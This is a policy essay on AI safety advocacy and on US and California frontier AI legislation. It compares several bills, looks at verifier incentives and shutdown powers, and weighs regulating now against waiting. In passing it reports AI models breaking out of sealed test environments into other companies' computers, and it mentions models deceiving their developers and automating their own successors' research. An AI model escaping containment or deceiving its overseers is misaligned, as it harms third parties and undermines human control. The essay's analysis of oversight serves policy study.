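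Small groups can win public statements of support. The same essay reports that three people at the campaign group ControlAI persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures, but Britain still has no frontier AI law. If politicians can satisfy campaigners by signing a statement, p may have risen less than a long list of supporters suggests.

Radical protest might help or hurt. Transformer describes research by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, on Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the blockades, but the researchers think they drew attention to insulation and helped more moderate groups win policy changes. This is plausible, but it is only one case, and other pressures could explain the changes.

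Violence is more likely to discredit a movement. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. Leaders can't control everyone who uses a public forum, but opponents may still blame the movement for what they do.

A movement can also become identified with one party. One commenter on Green-Lowe's essay thought the Biden administration's 2023 order had created lasting Republican opposition to AI safety, merely because Biden had adopted it. Others thought the opposition was real but weak, and the Trump administration's turn in 2026 suggests they were closer to the truth. Green-Lowe regretted that advocates had gone around Congress for an order that would have reduced the risk only slightly. He advises them to endorse only bills with sponsors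 from both parties, which may mean turning down a quicker win.

### The environmental movement

Tabarrok uses the American environmental movement of the 1970s as a reasonable upper limit on what AI safety advocates could achieve. In four years the United States adopted the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the Clean Air Act of 1970, the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act. All four are still in force, with amendments. He thinks the movement made a large difference, and one of his reasons is that these laws regulate the government itself and so don't clearly serve its interests.

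The National Environmental Policy Act requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving or funding them. Tabarrok calls the law a massive barrier to replacing fossil fuels. He writes that it has exemptions for oil, gas and highways but not for solar farms, wind farms or high-speed rail, and that a large oil company can handle the paperwork much more easily than a clean-energy start-up. In his view, the ordinary incentives of government made a law that the environmental movement had won work against the movement's goals. He warns that the same could happen to AI safety proposals, many of which would require developers to apply for permits.

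Elmore had cited the same law in 2023 as an encouraging example. She quoted estimates that agencies spend $1 billion a year preparing these assessments and take an average of 3.4 years to complete each one. She argued that a delay of a few years would be extremely valuable to someone who expects dangerous AI within five years.

They agree that NEPA delays projects but disagree about whether delay is good. That depends on what is delayed, since NEPA can hold up a wind farm as well as a coal mine. A slow review of AI models might likewise delay a tool that hospitals need to fix their software, while an openly released model from abroad goes unreviewed.

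Tabarrok's comparison also relies heavily on one law, NEPA. The environmental movement looks much more successful when judged by federal clean-air rules. In 1997 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that these rules had produced about $22 trillion in benefits between 1970 and 1990, mostly by preventing early deaths, at a cost of about $0.5 trillion. The agency was judging its own work, and its estimate depends on the value it put on a life, but even a tenth of those benefits would be more than four times the cost.

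Mass protest also deserves less credit for NEPA than it first seems to. President Nixon signed the act on 1 January 1970, almost four months before around 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day, so those demonstrations can't have caused it. Public concern had been growing for years, and the 1969 Santa Barbara oil spill had added to it. But the requirement for a detailed environmental statement owed much to Lynton Caldwell, a political scientist who advised the Senate committee and urged it to include a provision that would force agencies to act.

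That was content work by an outsider, and it became the most powerful part of the law. It probably needed public concern as well as his idea, since Congress would have had little reason to adopt the requirement if voters hadn't cared about pollution. The model separates generic advocacy from content work, but here each seems to have made the other more valuable.

The clause written in 1969 has lasted more than half a century, but its effects have depended on many people who had no part in drafting it. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that judges could enforce the procedure strictly, and environmental groups and local opponents of projects began using it in court. Caldwell later complained that officials concentrated on the paperwork and neglected the law's environmental goals. Congress did not add general deadlines and page limits for the assessments until 2023, and in 2025 the Supreme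 Court told judges to defer more to the agencies.

### Who does which kind of work?

If most people who want AI to be safe already do research, an extra person may add more by doing advocacy. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, the introduction to a series of essays, Green-Lowe writes that good policy ideas "aren't self-spreading or self-enacting." He thinks the field has far too many researchers and too few people talking to politicians, and estimates that US AI governance has 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

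He produced it in 2025 by reading organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles and sorting people by job title. He left out people working on technical safety, government employees and his own ten staff, who he expected would soon lose their jobs. Some researchers also meet officials, so he tried assuming that each researcher spends a tenth of their time on advocacy and is half as effective as a professional advocate. Under that assumption, there were still about 180 researchers to 65 advocates.

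He compares researchers to surveyors on a building site. One surveyor can greatly help a crew of 1,000 builders, but if there are only two people, both should be building. The formula for content work is similar, because it multiplies every improvement in design by the chance that the government acts. If that chance depends mainly on the number of advocates, a shortage of them makes research much less useful. But in 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model changed officials' minds within weeks without many new advocates, which made well-prepared policy ideas more valuable.

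Some of his evidence that attention was scarce is also out of date. In December 2024 he met at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. Two years later, data centres have been an issue in an election, and members of both parties are promoting AI bills. Many staff may still know little about how models fail, but it is harder to argue that Congress isn't paying attention.

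Recent estimates of staff and funding don't clearly show how much of either goes to generic advocacy and how much to content work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 500 people worked full-time on non-technical AI safety in 2025, up from 100 in 2022, while technical staff doubled from 300 to 600. The non-technical figure counts researchers, advocates and others together. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder in the field, gave $409 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1 billion in 2026. The bulletin doesn't separate advocacy from research.

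A former Center for AI Policy staff member estimated in 2025 that less than 3% of AI safety funding went to advocacy. He was arguing for more advocacy funding, and any such figure is uncertain because some think tanks both study and promote policies. Still, there are good reasons to expect the share to be small. American donors get no tax deduction for gifts to the kind of non-profit that can lobby without strict limits, and many foundations can't easily fund one. Funders also worry that careless campaigning will do damage. Manifund reports that the company running the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large donor, doesn't want to recommend grants for work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

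A shortage of advocates wouldn't necessarily mean a shortage of *generic* advocacy. The Center for AI Policy held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years, and its most traceable results were changes to the text of bills. In three cases a congressional office accepted its edits, including changes that gave a safety office more power and protected safety officials' funding. Green-Lowe would count this as advocacy, but it is also work on the content of policy.

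Green-Lowe also complains about a shortage of drafting. In a comment on his essays, he says he doesn't mind if the field proposes five or ten times as many ideas as it turns into formal policies, but he objects to its spending five or ten times as long on proposing them as on drafting them. Someone persuaded by Barnett could fully agree, because a general paper on the risks of open models neither makes a law more likely nor improves one that a committee is about to vote on.

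A donor who funds only technical improvements also depends on others to keep governments interested. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, describes a $63,000 grant to a group whose data standard lets people compare test results from different AI models. CAISI, the US government's testing office, has already adopted the standard, so this is a fairly clear example of outsiders shaping how a government does its work at low cost. But Founders Pledge warns that such technical capacity is "worthless if the institutions that use it get dismantled," and says that political support for Britain's AI Security Institute has weakened.

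## How much does the content of AI policy vary, and who settles it?

Outsiders can improve the content of AI policy only if it is not yet settled. As of December 2026, proposals in the US Congress differ a great deal. One bill could keep a dangerous model off the market, while another might not cover that model. But introducing a bill is easy, and far fewer of these designs might survive lobbying, a Senate vote and the president's veto.

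### What the bills would do

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democratic representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican representative Celeste Maloy. Democratic senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The third bill is Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act.

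A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give shutdown powers to the Department of Homeland Security instead. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced it in July with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

The table compares the four. Some FRONTIER entries come from the July text. A dash marks a point the published comparisons don't cover.

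| | SAFE (draft) | MONITOR | FRONTIER (revised) | Kill Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | – |
| Can the government stop a model? | Yes, and models must meet federal standards | Yes, and no model comes out without approval | Yes, but there are no binding federal standards | It can order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident |
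| Liability and fines | Developers are liable for unintended actions their models take against others | – | July text: fines of up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive | – |
| Automated AI research | The regulator can limit its pace and require human oversight | No direct limit | Disclosure and audits | – |
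| When duties start | Emergency orders almost at once, most of the rest after 18 months | – | July text: main rules within 180 days, company safety plans after about a year | Rules due within 90 days |

SAFE goes furthest on AI systems that help to build their successors. Its regulator could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", and Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. They consider the 18-month wait before most of the draft applies to be its biggest problem. If Congress passed it in April 2027, the wait would last until October 2028, near the end of the period that Aschenbrenner considers decisive.

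Some proposals cover who owns and runs AI companies as well as how they test models. Under a framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal, any AI company valued at $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, renewed every ten years. Its board would include a union representative, and it couldn't own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Jayapal hasn't yet turned the framework into a bill. Other proposals would ban superintelligence, according to Crowell & Moring.

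### One failed test under three bills

Suppose a large American developer is testing an unreleased model. The model breaks out of its sealed test environment and gets into another company's computers, much as OpenAI's models did in July, but does little damage. The developer wants its own researchers to start using the model immediately and plans to launch it in a month.

Under the SAFE draft, government evaluators inside the developer would test the model before the developer's researchers used it, so the evaluators would probably learn of the break-out quickly. The model would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block its release. The company whose computers the model entered might also have a claim against the developer. For the first 18 months, though, the government would have little more than its emergency power to halt the model.

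Under FRONTIER, the developer would deal first with a verifier it had hired. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. The developer would have to report it within 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong. If the verifier then recommended corrections in an assessment, the developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would have another seven to judge it. The regulator would receive the developer's full report within 30 days of the assessment, by which time the launch would be due.

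To stop the launch, the commerce secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. Officials and the developer could easily disagree about whether a nearly harmless break-in showed such a risk.

The verifier's standard also leaves room for argument. Under the July text, a developer meets it if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so the developer of a model with great promise for medicine could claim that it passes despite a worrying fault.

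The Kill Switch Act might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, even though Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that breach. The act covers only incidents that happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to others. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The testing exemption probably has a sensible purpose, since developers need to provoke bad behaviour in tests without risking a shutdown, but a model that gets into a stranger's computers during a test still does real harm.

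The act also covers a system only if its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It would not cover the most advanced models in their first year on sale if officials treated each new model as a new system, but it could apply from the first day if they treated the model as a new version of an existing product.

### Who should check the models?

FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on private verifiers. The argument for using private verifiers is that competition makes them better. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that no developer wants a verifier known for being slow or incompetent. A verifier that does shoddy or biased work could also lose its licence from the Commerce Department.

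Developers would avoid slow verifiers, and they might avoid strict ones too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so a verifier that lost one as a customer would lose about a fifth of the market. That gives verifiers a strong reason to be lenient. To limit this pressure, the July text includes conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly report by Congress's auditors on whether verifiers are still independent. It also protects a licensed verifier from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless the verifier commits wilful misconduct, so a careless one would mainly risk losing its licence.

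Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the government to check AI models at first. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* points out that no private market for this work exists yet, and proposes gradually handing the work over if a healthy market develops. This seems the better plan for the next few years, provided Congress pays for enough testers. Its weakness is that it gives more power to officials, who may have political reasons to pass or fail a model.

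### From a federal ceiling to a federal floor

Trahan has changed her position on state laws twice in six months. In June she and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte wanted preemption from the deal. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, says he had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept it. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had led her to support the bill.

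Many advocates disliked the draft. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The version of FRONTIER that Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July narrowed the clause to transparency, audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and set rules for their own purchases. The new clause would have displaced fewer laws than the June draft, but it had no end date, so the displacement could have been permanent.

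The July clause is also unclear about which laws it would displace. It bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers. "New" could mean that existing laws are safe, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targets. Judges might have had to interpret "new" to decide whether those three laws survived.

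In November Trahan moved to a federal floor, which would displace only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, according to Politico reporting cited by Lau and colleagues. That isn't surprising, because in July his office had circulated praise for the bill's "single, clear national standard" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte). A floor would not create a single standard, since companies would still have to follow any stricter state laws.

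The case for a floor was much the same in November as in June, but the election had changed who would control Congress. Democrats won the House by at least 259 seats to 173, so from January Trahan will no longer need Obernolte to pass a bill there. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair, has said he would reject a federal ceiling. The timing suggests that the election did more than the argument to produce the floor, although the critics had already worked out what Democrats should ask for.

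### Did outside experts change the text?

The changes between June and July are better evidence of outside influence because they came before the election. Trahan and Obernolte cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours and added a public register of large frontier developers. *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, attributes the narrower preemption and sharper audit rules to seven weeks of feedback.

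Several critics agreed that the sponsors had listened. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, worried about the June draft but praised the July bill after "substantial engagement and feedback". Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, opposed the first version and endorsed the second, according to Capitol Releases. Trahan's office chose which comments to publish, and both sides benefit from the story because it makes her look open-minded and the critics look influential. Still, a group that changes its public position has usually got something it wanted. The July breaches may have done as much as anyone's advice to shorten the deadline.

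California offers the clearest case. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked a group of academics for advice. Their report outlined a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. Senator Scott Wiener then rewrote SB 53 along similar lines in July 2025. The Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025) notes that he left out the earlier bill's liability for developers. The experts shaped the law largely because a governor with a veto had asked for their advice, and an equally good report that nobody had requested might have had little effect.

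A careful reader can still find plenty to correct in the July text of the FRONTIER Act. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong essay, notes that the office that would run the whole system is created in a single line of the definitions. The text also repeatedly cites lettered parts of a section whose parts are numbered, and these citations are evidently left over from an earlier draft.

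A more serious flaw is that the regulator can raise the bill's threshold for covered models but not lower it. The July text sets that threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as SB 53. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models may need less computing than that, and the regulator would have to ask Congress to amend the law to cover them. Changing "increase" to "increase or decrease" would fix this, but a campaign for a federal AI law seems very unlikely to mention that change.

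### Committees, ready drafts and money

A bill's contents can depend on which committees handle it. The June draft protected whistleblowers from retaliation, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). In July, ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized the new bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

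The most likely explanation is committee jurisdiction. FRONTIER drew only on the parts of the June draft that concerned the Commerce Department, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that it went to the committees on energy and commerce and on science. Obernolte's separate bill to protect AI whistleblowers had gone to the committee on education and the workforce, which had not acted on it. By keeping FRONTIER away from a third committee, the sponsors may have made it easier to pass but lost one of the main ways a regulator can learn what happens inside a laboratory.

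A single committee on AI could reunite these pieces. House Democrats have discussed creating one, though some incoming chairs oppose the idea. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee but lost the Democratic leadership contest on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't said whether he supports one.

Timing also matters. Trahan and Obernolte introduced FRONTIER on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, after seven weeks of revision. They had a text ready when Congress most wanted one, which is how Kingdon would expect a proposal to succeed. But it still hasn't passed, and by December Trahan was rewriting it. A ready draft may be more likely to set the starting point for the next round of bargaining than to become law.

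AI companies can draft bills too. In October Anthropic gave members of Congress a bill of its own, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. It would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and submit to outside evaluation. It would also override some state laws on these subjects, including California's. Anthropic based the bill on a framework that covers only companies that develop very large models and either have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

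Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* called the draft an attempt to pass preemption in the last weeks of a Republican Congress in exchange for transparency with little enforcement. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI found it "pretty reasonable" and better than FRONTIER on auditors' access to information, but weaker on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", so much of the dispute is about whether its draft is strong enough to justify preempting state laws.

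Companies also spend heavily on elections and lobbying. Hashim and colleagues expect spending on the 2028 election to far exceed what the industry spent in 2026. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, has been looking for Democratic lobbyists since the party won Congress. The effect of this spending is hard to tell. Industry groups wanted a federal law that would override stricter state laws, but none of the three leading bills now does that. Money may work better at keeping a bill from reaching a vote, an effect that can't be seen in the text of any bill.

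### What officials decide after a law passes

Even a finished law leaves many decisions to officials. Under California's SB 53, they have to decide what counts as an adequate safety framework or incident report. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report on carrying out the law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) identify three early choices: which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials should sort through incident reports. They expect these choices to shape how the state manages AI risks "for years to come".

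Officials can settle how detailed a developer's framework needs to be without any change to the law. One developer might write that it tests for dangerous cyber abilities "as appropriate", while another might name the tests, the score it would consider dangerous and what it would do next. If officials accept the first framework, other companies will have little reason to publish anything like the second, and nobody will be able to show later that a developer broke its own rules.

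Sorting incident reports could be just as important. An office with too few skilled staff might file a report that a model deceived its developers among dozens about minor faults. According to Singer and colleagues, SB 53 is meant to generate evidence for later policy. It would fail to do that if nobody read the reports.

This work is much less visible than a vote, which favors people who can follow it for months. Companies can pay staff to do that, but outsiders can do it too. One of the report's writers, Michael Chen, has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised the group, is at OpenAI. The same small set of people can evidently advise on a law and work for both the state and the companies the law covers. This spreads expertise but makes it harder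 to say who is an outsider.

Budgets can also settle the content of AI policy. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a framework that would require developers to submit models to CAISI, the federal testing office, before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI hadn't finished testing by a deadline. The rule's strength would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity to finish tests on time, and Congress could weaken it without changing the law by cutting the office's budget for staff.

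### Could a government abuse these powers?

An official who can halt a dangerous model can also use that power against a company the president dislikes. Bullock thought the emergency shutdown and rulemaking powers would be the easiest parts of FRONTIER for a hostile president to abuse, so someone who takes AI risk seriously might still want to limit them. The worry is plausible, since a federal judge found in August that the administration had punished Anthropic for its speech.

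FRONTIER's July text includes several protections:

- The commerce secretary must give reasons in writing and state what would end the order.
- A provisional order lapses after at most 45 days. A final one lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only on a new finding.
- The company can ask for a hearing, where the secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
- Congress gets a copy of every order within three days, and the public can read final orders, with some redactions.
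- A company can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington.

These protections are much better than the unpublished letter that took Fable 5 off the market, but they are weakest in the first few weeks. Courts mostly couldn't review a provisional order until a final order replaced it, unless the company argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. The Fable suspension lasted 18 days, so officials could have imposed all of it under a provisional order without a judge examining the evidence. A company that thought officials were punishing it for its opinions might have to wait to make that argument in court.

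The July text also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This clause may be the text's best protection, because it would stop officials from improvising with other laws. But it applies only if catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the stated reason. An official who cited espionage, or called a company an unreliable supplier, could argue that the clause didn't apply.

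Anthropic's draft would protect companies more. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before halting a model, and no other agency could suspend one. A dangerous model could keep running while the department sought an order. The delay might be short, since federal judges can issue emergency orders within hours, but a judge would have to understand the technical evidence just as quickly. Anthropic, which the government forced to withdraw its best models in June, has a strong interest in this design, so the proposal deserves close examination, though it may still be right.

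Licensing would create a different risk from an emergency power. Under a system like MONITOR's, where a model needs approval before release, officials who want to hurt a company could take a long time to answer, whereas an emergency power requires them to act and defend their reasons. A deadline would help, but if models were released automatically once it passed, an underfunded office might let dangerous ones through. The choice depends partly on whether one worries more about a malicious government or an incompetent one.

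A president could also abuse safety powers by sparing a friendly company. FRONTIER's July text partly guards against this by letting state attorneys general sue developers that break its rules on independent verification. But if the US attorney general then sues over the same violations, the state's case must pause until the federal one ends. A friendly administration could file a weak case to keep state cases on hold. Letting a state continue if the federal government doesn't pursue its case seriously would close much of that gap.

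### Do interests decide the content anyway?

Even if the bills differ, a sceptic could argue that expertise has little to do with which one wins. On this view, legislators accept good drafting when it doesn't harm the interests of powerful groups, and those groups decide everything important. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of frontier AI laws up to June 2026, supports this view. The strictest state bills failed, and the ones that became law were modest and mirrored what companies already did. In California, the governor vetoed the bill that included developer liability, and the milder SB 53 passed.

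The bills now before Congress can't refute this, because none of them has become law. Some are probably meant partly to please voters or to open negotiations. All of them will expire when the new Congress begins in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will have 56 senators, so most bills will need at least four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. They will also need President Trump's signature. A strong liability clause is much less likely to survive this process than a requirement to publish test results.

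But the limits that interest groups set on AI policy can move quickly. SB 1047 would have made developers build a way to shut their models down completely, and Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In November 2026 his own advisers recommended that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They also wanted the state, instead of the companies, to set baseline safety standards, and to have the power to cap AI systems' work on their own successors. California's AI companies were no poorer or less influential than in 2024, but models had escaped from tests, and a demand that once seemed extreme had become a governor's policy, though the legislature still has to agree to it.

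Interests within the AI industry are also divided. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a statement in July asking the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents his Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response. The bill would have CAISI track how far AI systems can do AI research by themselves, and let federal evaluators ask companies for their internal measurements. When an industry is divided like this, a legislator who wants to act can find support from both experts and companies.

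Powerful groups also can't fight over every clause. They are likely to spend most of their effort on preemption, liability and who can stop a release, and an outsider without allies will rarely win on those issues. Far fewer people will argue about whether a regulator can lower a computing threshold, or whether a break-out during a test counts as an incident. Those clauses could determine whether the law covers the next dangerous model.

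## Should rules be shaped now or left until more is known?

If early AI rules tend to last, so will their mistakes. Many state measures that barely passed were still law a century later, and Congress has kept its 1998 ban on breaking digital locks despite decades of complaints. Someone who agrees that the content of AI policy is still open could therefore conclude that legislators should leave it open until they know more.

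### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, a government can change its course easily but doesn't know enough about the harm to justify doing so. Once the harm is clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and "control has become costly and slow". Later writers call this the Collingridge dilemma.

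Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with Collingridge's answers to it. He wanted governments to keep several technical options open, and to favour decisions whose mistakes they could find quickly and fix cheaply. He distrusted projects with long lead times, huge capital costs and specialised infrastructure, because they are hard to change. This is a problem for AI because, although developers can retrain a model in months, the data centres behind it take years to build, and their owners will resist any rule that leaves the centres idle.

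Parson (2016) thinks in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that governments have done better since 1980 than the dilemma suggests. They did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, such as by releasing a known pollutant. They also did well with aviation and nuclear power, where a fairly small number of competent operators could build in several layers of protection without understanding every possible failure. They struggled when scientists discovered a new way for something to cause harm, when the harm depended on how people used a technology, or when a single name covered many different things. He puts AI in the last group.

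Some risks from frontier AI now look easier to manage than others. A model that breaks into computers does a familiar kind of harm, and only a few companies train the most capable models. Deception is harder to manage because researchers still disagree about how to detect it when a model conceals it. Officials probably know enough to require tests of models' hacking ability today, but a detailed legal test for deception could easily be wrong.

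### The case for waiting

Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025 why he favors waiting. He said people get angry when a government reacts to events instead of anticipating them, but democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to what the public wants.

Ball put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90% and called AI-assisted bioweapons a real threat, but his main worry was that early rules would commit policy to the wrong problem. He argued that nobody yet knows whether AI companies will resemble utilities that sell a standard product or a monopoly like Standard Oil. If the main danger turns out to be companies with too much power, open models might be the best protection, and a law written to stop rogue AI could have made them impossible to release. He admitted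 that open models might also turn out to be terrible.

This argument is good against licensing every powerful model but weak against smaller measures, which Ball accepts. He opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, then supported the milder SB 53 a year later because new reasoning models had impressed him. He also thinks government is the institution best placed to deal with unlikely catastrophes.

Ball's position depends on having enough time to react. He needed about a year to change his mind, but a legislature also has to pass a law, which took years or decades for most earlier technologies. Companies then need time to comply, and most of the SAFE draft would apply only after 18 months. If the first clear warning comes a year before the harm, a government that waits for it will act too late.

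The economist John Cochrane is more sceptical of regulation. He argues that people failed to foresee the main social effects of inventions from the printing press to the internet, so rules against AI's imagined effects on democracy will probably miss the real ones. He also expects companies to capture their regulators, and fears that rules on AI communication could become censorship. He would rely on competition and the rule of law instead.

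Cochrane is probably right that nobody can predict what AI will do to politics. But testers can find out whether a model can break into a computer without making such predictions, and OpenAI's models had done so by July 2026. Competition may not help much with this kind of harm, since it also gives companies a reason to cut testing short. Doubts about regulators needn't lead to a hands-off policy. One reader who shared Cochrane's doubts preferred an international pause because it would require less technical skill from officials than detailed rules.

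The forum essay *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* tells four short stories about rules that backfire. In one, a safety researcher is worried about what her company's new model might be able to do. The regulator's rules were written before the discovery that worries her, and they instead require her to fix a slight drop in how well the model recognises people with facial tattoos. Her manager tells her to work only on that or lose her job.

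In another, a regulator refuses computing power for harmless research into how models work but approves huge training runs at defence contractors, because its forms suit the contractors. In a third, a licensing law eliminates the useful open models, and three AI companies come to dominate the economy.

The essay presents these stories as patterns more than predictions, but says to expect several of them if heavy regulation passes. Fiction can't show how often that would happen, and Alice's story assumes that her company hires no extra staff to deal with the rules. Still, the problem is plausible, because a company that has to pass an official test will put its safety staff to work on passing it, even if they think the test measures the wrong thing. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) similarly warns that popular accounts of AI risk can narrow the policies that governments consider.

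The remaining story is equally an argument against waiting. In it, a hit film about an AI that kills everyone on Earth frightens American politicians into shutting down the country's AI laboratories. Research continues abroad, and within four years the same danger returns in countries that care less about safety. If Congress had already passed a sensible law, the panic might have led to a less drastic response.

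### What waiting costs

In The Regulatory Review, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser (2026) argue that not acting on AI is also a decision that shapes society. They compare inaction to letting pollution continue unchecked before cleaning it up. They also reject the idea that governments get only one chance, since legislators can change a rule when they learn more. Congress did this in 1954, when it opened nuclear power to private companies.

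But Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser concede that political agreement is hard to reach and that institutions prefer stability, so rules tend to stay even when the evidence changes. Their argument against waiting works only if legislators plan for revision from the start.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that delay can be far more damaging than acting early. The harm from delay often compounds, while the burden of early action often grows at a steady rate. For example, a harm that doubled every six months would be sixteen times as large after two years, whereas two years of extra safety testing might cost only about twice as much as one.

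This is a serious argument, but the harm from an early rule can also grow over time. A duty to report incidents probably imposes about the same burden each year, but a licensing system that keeps out new competitors could do more damage each year as the protected companies grow and spend more on defending it.

Waiting until everybody can see the danger also means writing rules in a hurry. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Officials barred foreigners from using Fable 5 three days after its release, with no agreed test of how dangerous it was. Some laws passed after disasters, such as the drug laws of 1938 and 1962, have held up well, but in both cases Congress had been working on a bill for years. The main risk is therefore reaching a crisis with nothing prepared.

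### Preparing first and deciding later

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly build their ability to regulate well later. They assume that AI as important as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do. They also think its military uses make some government oversight inevitable, and that governments need years to prepare for it.

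They accept a version of the inevitability argument but don't conclude that people should write detailed rules now. They think governments have been terrible at predicting technology. In 1992, for instance, Congress passed a law on home audio recording that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost at once.

Their main proposals are these:

- Developers should publish some safety information and report more sensitive details to the government. Under a proposed Biden-era rule, about five companies would have had to send the Commerce Department a report every few months. Independent audits would come later.
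- Federal law should protect any employee who reports a serious danger, even if the company has broken no law. California's SB 53 protects mainly those whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks.
- Congress should establish CAISI, the federal testing office, in law and give it more money. Britain gives its equivalent roughly ten times as much.
- The government should hire more technical experts than it needs today, and could keep a reserve of outside specialists to call on in an emergency.
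- Officials should write detailed standards for protecting model weights from theft, and could make companies meet them to win federal contracts.
- Congress should not displace state laws on a subject until it has decided on a federal approach to it.

They would spend almost without limit on such measures, arguing that the stakes are high enough to justify the cost even if a measure has a 95% chance of being wasted. This may be a good reason to increase the budget, but it doesn't help a government choose between projects that need the same few experts.

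### Problems with building capacity

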